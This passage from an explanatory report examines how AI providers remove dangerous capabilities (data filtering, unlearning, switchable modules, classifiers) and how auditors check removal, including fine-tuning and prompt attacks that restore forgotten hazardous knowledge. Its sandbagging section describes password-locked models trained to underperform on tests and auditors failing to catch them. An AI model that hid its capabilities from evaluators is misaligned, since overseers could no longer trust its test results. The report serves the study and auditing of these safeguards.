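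Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reported. Moonshot also reported that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later ran K3.1 Pro on three new *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), no open-weight model had reached this level before, though neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the institute's hardest range.

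In June, the US government allowed only approved organisations to use Mythos 5. By November, anyone could download a model with comparable hacking skills, even though its developer, Moonshot, had deliberately tried to reduce them. Anthropic has more capable models than Mythos 5, so Moonshot may well have kept to its aim. But the result would have done very little to satisfy a regulator that had asked for the hacking ability to be removed.

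Anthropic tried to limit the same skill in a closed model, Claude Opus 4.7, and "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities during training. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor and 83.1% for the restricted model Mythos Preview. The score barely changed from its predecessor's while the model improved considerably at software engineering, as would be expected if the reduction had worked. But a difference of 0.7 points could also be ordinary variation between models, and these scores don't include a normally trained version of Opus 4.7, the kind of comparison Moonshot made for K3.1 Pro.

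Anthropic supplemented the reduction by releasing Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block prohibited or high-risk cyber requests. It also invited security professionals doing legitimate work to join a verification programme.

### Altering a finished model

Unlearning starts from the finished model, so the provider does not need a new pre-training run. The difficulty is removing the forbidden knowledge without damaging everything else. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compared seven methods on two models with about 8 billion parameters each, measuring the effect on WMDP and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

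They then compressed the models and repeated the WMDP test. Developers often round each weight to one of 16 values, which can be stored in 4 bits, so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on the biology questions. Guessing gives 25% on both tests.

| Method | What it does | Forbidden biology | After compression | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
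| None | Leaves the original model as it is | 76.3% | – | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent | Trains the model to get the forbidden material wrong | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| Surgical gradient ascent | Does the same, but in three layers only | 54.7% | 57.3% | 48.3% |
| NPO | Marks forbidden answers as undesirable and keeps the model close to the original | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| SimNPO | Uses a simpler variant of NPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
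| GU+SimNPO | Adds a step meant to protect permitted tasks | 23.0% | 23.0% | 20.0% |
| LUNAR | Redirects the model's internal signals | 62.1% | 63.8% | 57.1% |
| MANSU | Changes only the parts that seem to carry the knowledge | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Gradient ascent, SimNPO and GU+SimNPO reduced the biology score to about chance, but they also left the model close to chance on general knowledge, so a provider couldn't sell it. LUNAR did little harm to general knowledge but removed little of the biology knowledge.

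MANSU, the researchers' own method, first locates the components that most influence the forbidden answers, much as Das and Roy did to measure how concentrated a capability is. It then changes only those components and avoids the weights that matter most for permitted tasks. The modified model scored only three points lower on general knowledge, but it kept about a third of the original's advantage over guessing on the forbidden questions.

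Sadhu and colleagues overstate how well MANSU preserves other abilities when they call it the first method to combine real forgetting with preserved abilities and resistance to compression. On WMDP questions that the methods were not supposed to affect, the MANSU model's accuracy fell 24 points, from 76.3% to 52.3%, while its score on forbidden questions fell 33 points. The paper's target was to lose no more than two points on permitted material. On the other model, Qwen-3-8B, MANSU reduced the forbidden biology score only from 80.3% to 61.7%.

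Compression can undo unlearning because the usual methods spread their changes thinly over billions of weights. Each change is far smaller than the gap between the values a compressed weight can take, so rounding tends to erase it. MANSU enlarges small changes until they cross the gap. Without this step, the knowledge can return. When the researchers compressed Qwen-3-8B after unlearning with SimNPO, its score on the hacking questions rose by 13 points. A requester should therefore insist on testing the version that users will get.

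A provider can also train the model against a simulated attacker that repeatedly tries to restore the capability. Siddiqui and colleagues say this *adversarial training* takes a prohibitive amount of computing, and note that the resulting models often fail against attacks that were not used in training.

### Building a model in removable parts

A provider could train two models, one for the homework company that wants no discussion of toxins and one for the poison-control centre that needs it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which is intended to achieve the same result with a single training run.

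Most language models are *transformers*, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains a block of units, known as an MLP, that holds a large share of the model's weights. GRAM keeps this block as the *core* and adds a much smaller block, or *module*, for each sensitive field. The layer adds up the results of all the blocks that are switched on:

output = core(input) + *m*₁ × module₁(input) + *m*₂ × module₂(input) + …

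Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

Before training, the developers label their text as general or as belonging to one of the sensitive fields. The model then learns from it in batches, and the label on a batch determines which weights can change:

- On a virology batch, the core and the virology module predict the text together. The training algorithm always updates the virology module, but it updates the core only some of the time, in half of the batches in the main experiment.
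- On a general batch, the algorithm updates the core. In a fifth of these batches it also switches on one module at random and updates that too, so that the core learns to work with or without company.
- Modules that are off during a batch take no part in the prediction and don't change.

Most of what the model learns specifically from virology papers therefore accumulates in the virology module. Setting that module's *m* to zero removes its contribution from every layer, and the core then runs as it did in most general batches. When the researchers gradually raised a module's *m* from zero to one, the capability returned gradually and general performance stayed the same.

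Training the core on virology batches more often makes the complete model better at virology, but also leaves more of that capability in the model when the module is off.

### Measuring what remains

Roland and colleagues measure the remainder with the *compute ratio*. They first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record how its error in predicting text from each field falls as training proceeds. For any other model, they find the point at which the baseline made the same error, and divide that amount of training by the baseline's full amount:

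CR(*M*, *D*) = *L*⁻¹(error of *M* on *D*) / *L*⁻¹(error of the baseline on *D*)

Here *M* is the model being tested, *D* is text from one field, and *L* is the curve that gives the baseline's error after a given number of training steps. Its inverse, *L*⁻¹, gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given error. If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and a model with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 6,000, that model's compute ratio for virology is 0.6.

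Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for everything the provider wants to keep and 0 for everything it wants to remove. Zero is unrealistic because the model learns grammar and ordinary vocabulary from general text, and virology papers use them too. Training brings its biggest improvements early, so a model with a ratio of 0.6 may predict virology text almost as well as the baseline, and the ratio shouldn't be read as the share of virology knowledge that remains.

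### Sixteen models for the price of one

The researchers first tested GRAM on a toy problem, using a model with 26 million parameters trained on two million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics. They gave four topics their own modules. With the module for alien encounters on, GRAM reached a ratio of 0.99 on those stories, the same as a model trained on filtered data. On stories about deadlines, a topic whose module was off, the ratio was 0.61 for GRAM and 0.65 for filtering.

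The main experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general web text, scientific papers and code. The four sensitive fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or proprietary code. Each field added about 40 million tokens.

Roland and colleagues compared five *capability profiles*, or sets of capabilities the model should have. One covered general text alone, and the others each added one of the four fields. Filtering required training a separate model for each profile, which took five times the computing power of an ordinary training run. GRAM produced all five profiles from one run with the same computing power as the baseline, and increased the number of active MLP weights by at most 10%. It roughly matched filtering on general text, the field left on and the fields switched off.

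It was also roughly as resistant as filtering to an attempt to restore the missing fields with about half a million tokens of extra training. The same attempt mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about forbidden text.

Four modules that can each be on or off allow more than five profiles:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

The four modules can be turned on or off in 16 combinations. A provider that filtered training data instead would have to train 16 models to offer the same choice. Roland and colleagues didn't report results for every combination, but the virology module worked as well with all four modules on as it did alone. This is encouraging, because the model had never trained with all four on.

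A simpler design did nearly as well in the main comparison. In this design, a general model is trained on filtered data and frozen, and then a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, is trained for each sensitive field. The design also matched filtering when one adapter was active, but the adapters interfered with one another when several were active. It may suit a provider whose customers each need only one sensitive field.

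### When half the labels are missing

So far, all the text had been correctly labelled. A provider working with billions of web documents can't expect that, so Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with only half of the training data labelled. The average compute ratio on the forbidden fields (lower is better) was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters.

Filtering did badly because it can remove only labelled text. It treated the unlabelled virology papers as general text, so the model learned from them. For unlabelled batches, GRAM instead switched on the core and all the modules and updated them all. The researchers think a module already specialised in virology then absorbs most of what the model learns from further virology papers, labelled or not, but they haven't confirmed this.

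This may be the paper's most useful result for removal requests. Jha and colleagues found even a single song in unlikely places, so a classifier meant to detect help with toxins would probably miss a great deal. But its mistakes would be less evenly spread than those in this experiment. If it missed nearly everything in Portuguese, for example, the module might learn too little Portuguese virology to attract the rest.

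### Larger models and other limits

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and examined the profile with general text and virology turned on. As the models grew, filtering, GRAM and the adapters all became more effective at keeping out the other three fields, while the loss on permitted text stayed small. The team tentatively suggests that small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with every field, while larger models learn more that is specific to a field, so their performance in that field drops more without it.

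The larger models also resisted retraining better. Part of that trend comes from the test's design, because the simulated attacker always had the same half-million tokens even as the training data grew. The team could run each method only once at the two largest sizes. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters did not fit the trend, which the researchers attribute to their settings.

Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest of these models. Anthropic collaborated on the research, and its account, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, states that no production Claude model uses GRAM and that the company isn't sure one ever will. Building GRAM into a commercial training process would take considerable work. Nobody has yet tested whether the separation persists after the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The compute ratio measures how well a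 model predicts text, not how much it could help someone in a laboratory.

Overlapping abilities are a problem for both filtering and GRAM. Virology and nuclear physics have their own literature and vocabulary, so a developer can label text about them fairly cleanly. Hacking is mostly ordinary programming used for a particular purpose, and Moonshot's small reduction suggests that it would be hard to isolate in its own module. A ministry's ban on "working out why a preparation failed" would be harder still to implement, because the chatbot would need the same reasoning to help a chemistry student.

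GRAM also works only for fields that the developers labelled before training. If they built modules only for virology and nuclear physics, the health ministry's request about toxins would come too late, and the provider would have to use another method or retrain the model. Requesters would therefore gain a lot from telling providers what they want removed before training starts.

### What a provider can do, and how soon

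A classifier is usually the quickest response for a model that runs on the provider's own computers. Anthropic had a new one ready within 18 days of the June shutdown. The provider can also loosen the rules later. For example, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5 match those on Fable 5, except that they allow one more kind of work on flaws in source code. But Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to make such safeguards robust without affecting harmless requests.

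It would make sense for the ministry to accept a classifier now and ask for filtering or a separate module in the next model. This wouldn't help with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, since none of these methods can change their copies.

| Method | Time to act | Main cost | Reversibility | Damage to neighbouring tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Weeks or months for a new pre-training run; less if the provider filters only the later stages | A training run for each capability profile; the filter itself can add less than 1% | The provider has to train on the missing material | No significant loss in Anthropic's test on ordinary chemistry and biology; stricter filters risk more |
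| Unlearning | Shorter, because the provider starts from the finished model | Extra training, then new tests on the version that users get | The provider can return to a saved copy of the original; compression may undo the change by accident | Often severe when the method removes most of the forbidden knowledge |
| Switchable modules | Immediate if the right module exists; otherwise a new pre-training run | One training run for all profiles, up to 10% more active MLP weights, and labelling in advance | The provider can switch the module back on at once, unless it deleted the module before publishing the weights | Small in models of up to 5 billion parameters; unsolved where abilities overlap |
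| Classifier | Days or weeks | Building it and running it on every request | The provider can change the rules without retraining the model; anyone with the weights can leave the classifier out | The model loses nothing, but users lose the harmless requests that the classifier blocks |

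## Experiments on checking whether a capability is gone

After a provider filters its data, alters its model or adds a classifier, it will want to tell the health ministry that its chatbot no longer helps with toxins. How thoroughly the ministry can check this claim depends on what the provider lets an auditor do.

| The auditor's access | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the public product | The product gave no forbidden help in answer to these questions | Whether the model still has the capability behind a filter |
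| Questions to the model without its outer safeguards | The model gives no forbidden help when asked in these ways | Whether another question format or some extra training would bring the capability out |
| Permission to fine-tune | The capability doesn't return within a stated amount of training | Whether more training or better data would restore it |
| Weights and training records | Known methods find no trace of the capability, and the records fit the provider's account | Whether a better method would find one, and whether the records are genuine |

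### Asking the model questions

Some techniques that researchers call unlearning leave the model unchanged. They rewrite the user's question before it reaches the model, or use a second model to steer the answer. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that anyone with access to the underlying model can recover the information immediately. An auditor who can use only the public product can't distinguish such a model from one that has lost the information, so it is worth asking the provider to switch off any question rewriting or second model.

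A model that refuses to answer a question may still contain the knowledge needed to answer it. Proud and Fram trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 in the test. They then had a weaker model generate possible answers and asked the refusing models to say yes or no to each. When the right answer was on the list, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. This result is less impressive given that the weaker model's own majority answer was right for 85.2% of all the facts, slightly more than the refusing models got right across all the facts.

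Their experiment with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal signals on chosen topics, is more convincing. In the eight runs with the deepest edits, the models ranked the right completion first for only 47% to 60% of the facts. But when the researchers compared how strongly the models answered "yes" to each candidate completion, the right one came first every time. The ministry's auditor should therefore test the same knowledge in several formats.

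### What a little training brings back

Testers who are allowed to fine-tune the model can run a much harder test. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues examined a model that had been treated with RMU, an unlearning method, to remove hazardous biology knowledge. It scored 29.9% on the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark, not far above guessing. After training on five examples of material it was supposed to keep, it scored 62.4%, close to its original 64.4%. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) recount these results in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*.

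*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether other methods did better. The study used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B, covering eight unlearning methods, and tried five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with the weights or internal signals. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions for the original model and four of the methods.

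| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

An auditor who could only prompt the model would probably have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, but tampering brought most of it back. Only TAR, which was designed to resist tampering, held up well, and it left the model barely able to converse.

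Fine-tuning is also informative about a hosted chatbot that users can't retrain. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK's AISI then contributed a prompt attack it had kept secret from outside researchers, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. An auditor can therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might achieve, though the evidence all comes from versions of a single model.

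Two papers from November 2026 found that fine-tuning can restore a removed capability. Das and Roy used gradient ascent to lower Qwen3-8B's hazardous-biology score from 64.8% to 38.9%, but the score rose to 61.0% within 25 steps of fine-tuning. Their own method slowed the recovery, but the score still reached 58.4% after 100 steps.

Proud and Fram tested the removal of a skill instead of facts. They removed a model's ability to write Perl and tested whether its programs worked by running them. By editing a single layer, they reached their target in all five attempts while keeping damage to the model's ability to write two other programming languages within their limits. But all five edited models regained at least half of the lost performance after training on eight examples.

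A customer could also undo a removal by accident. *BLUR* (2025) describes unlearned models that regained biosecurity knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose data. A company that customises an unlearned model should therefore have it tested again.

By contrast, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining. A model that never learned the material apparently needs far more training to acquire it, so recovery in 16 steps is good evidence that the unlearned models had kept most of it.

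### When the test teaches the answer

A model's test accuracy can also recover quickly even if the capability is gone. Feng and colleagues took a small model that predated a set of questions about invented authors, so it couldn't have known the answers. They trained it on some of the questions and tested it on others about different authors. Its accuracy still rose significantly, so the training must have taught it patterns in the questions.

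A long enough prompt can carry answers too. One published attack puts a computer-generated string of 100 tokens in front of each question, and had raised an unlearned model's score on about 1,300 WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. Storing that many answers, each a choice among four, takes roughly

1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

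This calculation shows only that the string could have contained the answers. But Feng and colleagues also built a string, using a copy of a model trained on the test questions, that raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had not undergone unlearning, so there was no removed knowledge to recover. The marking method also affected scores. An unlearned model under this kind of attack scored 53.9% when the researchers checked which answer letter it ranked highest, but 26.3% when it had to write out the answer.

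The best safeguard is to compare recovery against a model retrained without the material, as Yoon and colleagues recommend. If that model improves just as quickly, the fine-tuning probably taught the capability. Few auditors will have such a model for a commercial chatbot, because producing one requires the expensive retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid. As a cheaper precaution, Feng and colleagues suggest limiting how much information a test may put into the model and publishing the limit.

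### Testing the copy that people will use

In May 2026, Sadhu and colleagues proposed MANSU because compressing a model to 4-bit precision can undo unlearning. With the usual unlearning methods, the average change to a weight was 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between the values a compressed weight can take.

The paper's results on recovery under compression are mixed, although it presents such recovery as a failure of every gradient-based method. In the Llama-3.1-8B results given earlier, compression raised the biology score for only three of the six existing methods. Hu and colleagues also found that compression recovered little when the forgotten material was personal data.

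Lower precision can also hide a recovery. Proud and Fram retrained a model that had lost its Perl skill, then tested it at 16-bit precision, which developers normally use to publish weights. After the gentlest retraining, 82% of the recovered skill disappeared at that precision, but nearly all of it survived when the retraining was somewhat stronger. An auditor of a hosted model should test the version the provider runs, and test again if the provider compresses it. For an open-weight model, the auditor has to test several precisions, because downloaders can choose their own.

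### Looking at weights and records

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares access to a model's internals with reading a program's source code, which gives much stronger assurance than trying to break in from outside. Hu and colleagues demonstrated the advantage by training a model to memorise the postcodes and other details of 400 invented people, then making it unlearn some of them. When asked directly for a forgotten postcode, the model typically produced nonsense, but the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by examining the probabilities it assigned to letters and digits.

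A postcode has one correct value, which makes this kind of audit unusually easy. "Help with toxins" doesn't, so the ministry's auditor would need a more general method. Sadhu and colleagues propose tracing which connections inside the model drive the forbidden answers, before and after unlearning:

CAD = total change in the connections' influence / their total original influence

A value near 0 means the mechanism is still intact, even if the answers have changed. LUNAR, which redirects internal signals, scored 0.04 on the biology test, and MANSU scored 1.14. But SimNPO, which had destroyed most of the model's general knowledge, scored 1.43. A high value can therefore indicate general damage, so the auditor has to check what else the model has lost.

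*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) cites a proof that a dishonest provider could forge the training records that might show whether a model ever saw the material. Under certain assumptions, including an unlimited supply of data, some other set of documents would produce the same sequence of weight changes. The provider could present those documents as its training data, and a check of the calculations would not reveal the substitution. Such a forgery may still be hard to construct, but the proof is a good reason to have a third party keep the records from the start.

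### Why "as if never learned" is a difficult legal standard

A law could require the altered model to behave as if it had never learned the material. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that a common and efficient class of methods can't guarantee this. The paper calls these methods *local* because they calculate every change from the material to be forgotten, without using the rest of the training data or the model's history.

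The difficulty is that developers train models in stages, and two models trained on the same data in a different order end up with different weights. A simplified model with a single weight *θ* shows what happens next. Suppose it has to forget one example with input *x* and answer *y*. Its error is (*xθ* − *y*)², and gradient ascent increases the error in steps of size *η*:

new *θ* = *θ* + 2*ηx*(*xθ* − *y*)

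If two models start with different weights, the *y* terms cancel when one update is subtracted from the other, which leaves

difference after *t* steps = (1 + 2*ηx*²)*ᵗ* × starting difference

If 2*ηx*² is 0.1, 50 steps multiply the difference by about 117. Yu and colleagues prove that the predictions of linear models with many weights also move apart exponentially. Two models that keep moving apart can't both stay close to the same retrained model, so the method must fail for at least one of them.

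Even if retraining in a different order produced a different target for each model, the distance between the two targets would stay fixed, and the gap between the unlearned models would eventually exceed it. In practice, the gap may not grow that large, because developers stop unlearning early to avoid wrecking the model.

The proof doesn't cover language models, so the researchers ran experiments on five of them, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets, varying when it learned to refuse unsafe requests, and then made it unlearn those refusals. The effect of unlearning on mathematical accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of the datasets. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the model had learned the refusals last.

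In a smaller experiment, a model unlearned one wording of an unsafe answer. A differently worded answer with the same meaning also became less likely for only two of six training orders, although the unlearning procedure was the same for all six.

A legislator who wants "as if never learned" should therefore not accept an ordinary unlearning run as compliance. The proof does not rule out methods that use the rest of the training data or prepare for deletion during training, such as the switchable modules described earlier. Providers who planned for this standard can realistically meet it, but others usually have to retrain.

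### Judging a model by its outputs

Alkhatib and colleagues argued in October 2026 that closeness to a retrained model is the wrong goal anyway. A retrained model can still produce what the requester objects to. They got pictures of SpongeBob SquarePants from CommonCanvas, the openly licensed image generator that also produces something very like Mickey Mouse. They would set limits on outputs instead. Applied to the ministry's request, their definition requires that

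P(useful answer to a permitted question) ≥ 1 − *α*

P(no useful answer to a forbidden question) ≥ *β*

The pass marks in the ministry's invented specification correspond roughly to *α* = 0.03 and *β* = 0.999. A provider may meet them by any means, including a filter, and an auditor can check compliance without a retrained model.

The paper answers three objections:

- Data protection law often concerns whether a company used someone's data, which outputs can't settle. Alkhatib and colleagues accept this and would pursue protection of the weights separately.
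- Somebody has to decide in advance what counts as a bad output. They consider this an advantage, because it makes the intended harm explicit.
- The guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the test questions, which fails when people deliberately look for gaps. They expect statistical methods for changing conditions to help.

The third answer is the least convincing for toxins, since a determined poisoner will look for exactly the questions that the test missed.

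For a hosted chatbot, the output standard nevertheless suits the ministry better. Everyone reaches the model through the provider's system, so the ministry can test what users get and the provider can repair any gaps found. Meeting the "as if never learned" standard would require an expensive change to the model, which might still be able to work out a recipe from ordinary chemistry. That standard is better for a patient whose records a company used unlawfully, because a filter would not address the unlawful use.

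Limiting the outputs of an open-weight model's original release gives little protection, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the filter and retrain it. The "as if never learned" standard gives more protection, since models that never saw the material resist retraining much better, but it doesn't stop someone from pasting a recipe into the prompt.

Proud and Fram use a criterion that combines the two ideas. The model's score on the forbidden task must stay below a limit in every question format and after every attack within a fixed budget, and its permitted abilities may decline only slightly. The criterion still tests outputs, but it does so after tampering. It is probably the best choice for open weights, although none of the methods they tested met it.

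### Models that underperform when tested

All these tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. A removal request could give a capable model a reason to *sandbag*, or conceal what it can do during an evaluation. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test for this. The model answers harmless data-analysis questions with or without a note warning that a high score will lead to the removal of some of its capabilities. A lower score with the note would suggest sandbagging.

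*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well auditors can detect models that hide capabilities. One team prepared five versions of a 70-billion-parameter model and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditing team had to identify the two models trained to do badly.

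The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal signals, and they classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

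Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, though it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. This is encouraging for the ministry, which mostly needs to know whether the capability is there, and much less whether the model was sandbagging. But demonstrations from other tests didn't work, so an auditor might need a worked example of the forbidden task and would have to keep it secure. Models trained to respond to a password may also be easier to expose than ones that learned to sandbag in some other way.

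A check that takes less effort comes from neuropsychology. Someone guessing on four-option questions should get about 25% right, so a much lower score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this method on small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so a score near 25% doesn't rule out sandbagging.

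### Who carries out independent checks

Several governments now test models themselves. AISI measured the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the safeguards on Fable 5. Provincial regulators in China put test questions to chatbots before launch. The European Commission has the strongest formal powers, since it can demand the weights and permission to modify the system. It isn't known to have used these powers on a model. None of these bodies is known to have certified that a provider removed a named capability.

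*TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks, defences and scoring methods in one toolkit, so two auditors can run the same test and compare results. But a provider can train its model to withstand a published test, so the ministry should have its auditor keep some attacks secret, as AISI did.

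## A mathematical model of inspection and fines

An auditor must decide how many tests to pay for, and a provider that knows the tests are imperfect must decide how thorough a removal is worth the cost. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models these decisions as a game, meaning that each side's best choice depends on what the other does. The model covers requests to delete personal data, so it needs to be adapted somewhat before the health ministry can use it.

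### Certified unlearning

The game measures deletion with *ε* and *δ*, the two numbers that Marino and colleagues use to compare unlearning with retraining. An unlearning method is *certified* if someone has proved that it keeps both within stated limits. At *ε* = 1, a result can be up to about 2.7 times as likely under either procedure as under the other, apart from an allowance *δ*, typically around one in a billion. A low *ε* therefore means thorough deletion, and an infinite *ε* means the provider has ignored the request.

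In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), Guo, Goldstein and colleagues developed such a method for linear classifiers, which are far simpler than chatbots. Researchers have since extended the proofs to neural networks. However, according to *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), when a guarantee has to hold for every possible starting model, it can be impossible to promise both good performance and less computation than retraining.

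### What each side wants

The provider chooses *ε*. Thorough deletion makes the model less accurate, and the game values the resulting model at

−*Gη*²/*ε*

where *η* is the share of the training data to be deleted and *G* combines several features of the model, including its number of parameters. Halving *ε* doubles the loss, and doubling the share of deleted data quadruples it. The formula comes from a theoretical upper limit on the model's error, so the real loss may be smaller.

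The auditor chooses *m*, the number of tests, and pays *c* for each. A single failed test means non-compliance. The provider then pays a fine *p* and has to redo the deletion to a required standard, *ε*₀. Leaving false alarms aside, the game sets the chance of detection at

1 − e^(−*mε*)

so more tests and sloppier deletion both make detection likelier. The provider weighs the two possible outcomes by their chances:

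e^(−*mε*) × (−*Gη*²/*ε*) + (1 − e^(−*mε*)) × (−*p* − *Gη*²/*ε*₀)

The first part covers passing every test and the second covers getting caught. The auditor wants income from fines, low testing costs and a low *ε*.

An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Lin and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, with some testing and some shortfall in deletion. If the auditor never tested, the provider would ignore every request, which would make testing worthwhile. If the auditor tested endlessly, the provider would delete so thoroughly that many of the tests would waste money. Higher fines reduce the shortfall, but in their simulations the effect levelled off once the fine exceeded about twice the cost of a test.

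Oddly, the detection formula doesn't exempt a provider that has met the required standard. If *ε*₀ is 0.1 and the auditor runs seven tests, a provider at exactly 0.1 still fails about half the time.

### Why inspections can fall as requests rise

In the game, the auditor inspects more as people ask for more data to be deleted, but only up to a point. As the share of deleted data rises, thorough deletion costs the provider more, so it deletes less thoroughly. Each test then becomes more likely to expose the shortfall, and eventually the auditor can save money by running fewer tests while catching the provider more often.

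The table illustrates this with the paper's equations and most of its simulation settings: a fine of 20, a cost of 1 per test, a required standard of 0.1 and *G* = 2,000. The figures are not published results, and they ignore false alarms. The number of tests is an average, so it may not be a whole number.

| Share of data to delete | Provider's *ε* | Auditor's tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
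| 1% | 0.060 | 3.0 | 16% |
| 2% | 0.084 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 5% | 0.141 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.167 | 7.2 | 70% |
| 20% | 0.175 | 7.2 | 71% |

The number of tests falls by only about 3% from its peak. With a fine of 30 it falls by about 11%, and with a low enough fine it doesn't fall at all. An auditor planning a budget would learn more from the top of the table, where the number of tests more than doubles.

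Lin and colleagues suggest that China fits this pattern because its 2025 rules require less frequent audits while deletion requests are probably growing. The example is weak because the regulator relaxed a proposal about companies' own audits, which is not evidence that it cut its inspections. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Administrative Measures for Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits* (2025), companies that handle the data of more than 10 million people must audit themselves, or hire an agency to do it, at least every two years. According to Mayer Brown's *China Finalises the Measures for Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits* (2025), a 2023 draft had proposed yearly audits above 1 million people.

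### Why announcing the policy helps the auditor

In the version described so far, the provider doesn't know how many tests the auditor will run. Lin and colleagues prove that the auditor always does better by announcing the number first.

Announcing the number can't leave the auditor worse off, because the auditor can always announce the number it would have chosen in secret, and the provider will respond as before. Usually some other number is better, because an announced number, unlike a secret one, can influence the provider's decision. In von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector with a limited number of visits also gains by committing to a random schedule in advance, and the other side then obeys the law for as long as any visits remain.

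But announcing the number of tests may benefit the auditor and harm the people who asked for deletion. In the example above with 5% of the data to delete, an auditor that gives equal weight to its finances and to *ε* would announce 4.6 tests instead of secretly running 7.4. The provider would respond with weaker deletion, raising *ε* from 0.141 to 0.165, and the chance of detection would fall from 64% to 53%. The auditor's income from fines, minus its costs, would rise from 5.5 to 6.1. Lin and colleagues attribute such gains partly to higher fine revenue, but by their formulas expected fines fall here from 12.9 to 10.7, and the auditor gains because it saves more on tests than it loses in fines.

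An auditor that cared enough about deletion would announce more tests than it would have run in secret. To do so in this example, it would have to value one unit of *ε* at about 50 units of money.

To estimate the gains, Lin and colleagues trained a simple classifier with 7,850 parameters on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. They compared the results with "traditional risk-based auditing", in which the auditor sets the number of tests from the estimated risk and the cost, without considering how the provider will react. Announced auditing improved the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% and the provider's by up to 74.6%. Undisclosed auditing that considered the provider's reaction improved these payoffs by up to 1,405% and 72.1%, respectively.

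The large percentages for the auditor are maximums. The improvements were largest when the share of deleted data was small, where payoffs can be close to zero and a modest gain is a large percentage. With 1% of the data to delete and the settings used above, switching from secret to announced tests raises the auditor's payoff from 0.11 to 0.40, an increase of over 250%. Lin and colleagues call announced auditing a "win-win", which is accurate for the two players, but the people who want their data deleted aren't players in the game.

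### How little one test may detect

A test can accuse a provider whose model really was retrained without the data, which is a false alarm, or it can miss a model that was only unlearned. If *a* is the false-alarm rate and *b* the rate of misses, certified unlearning puts two limits on every possible test:

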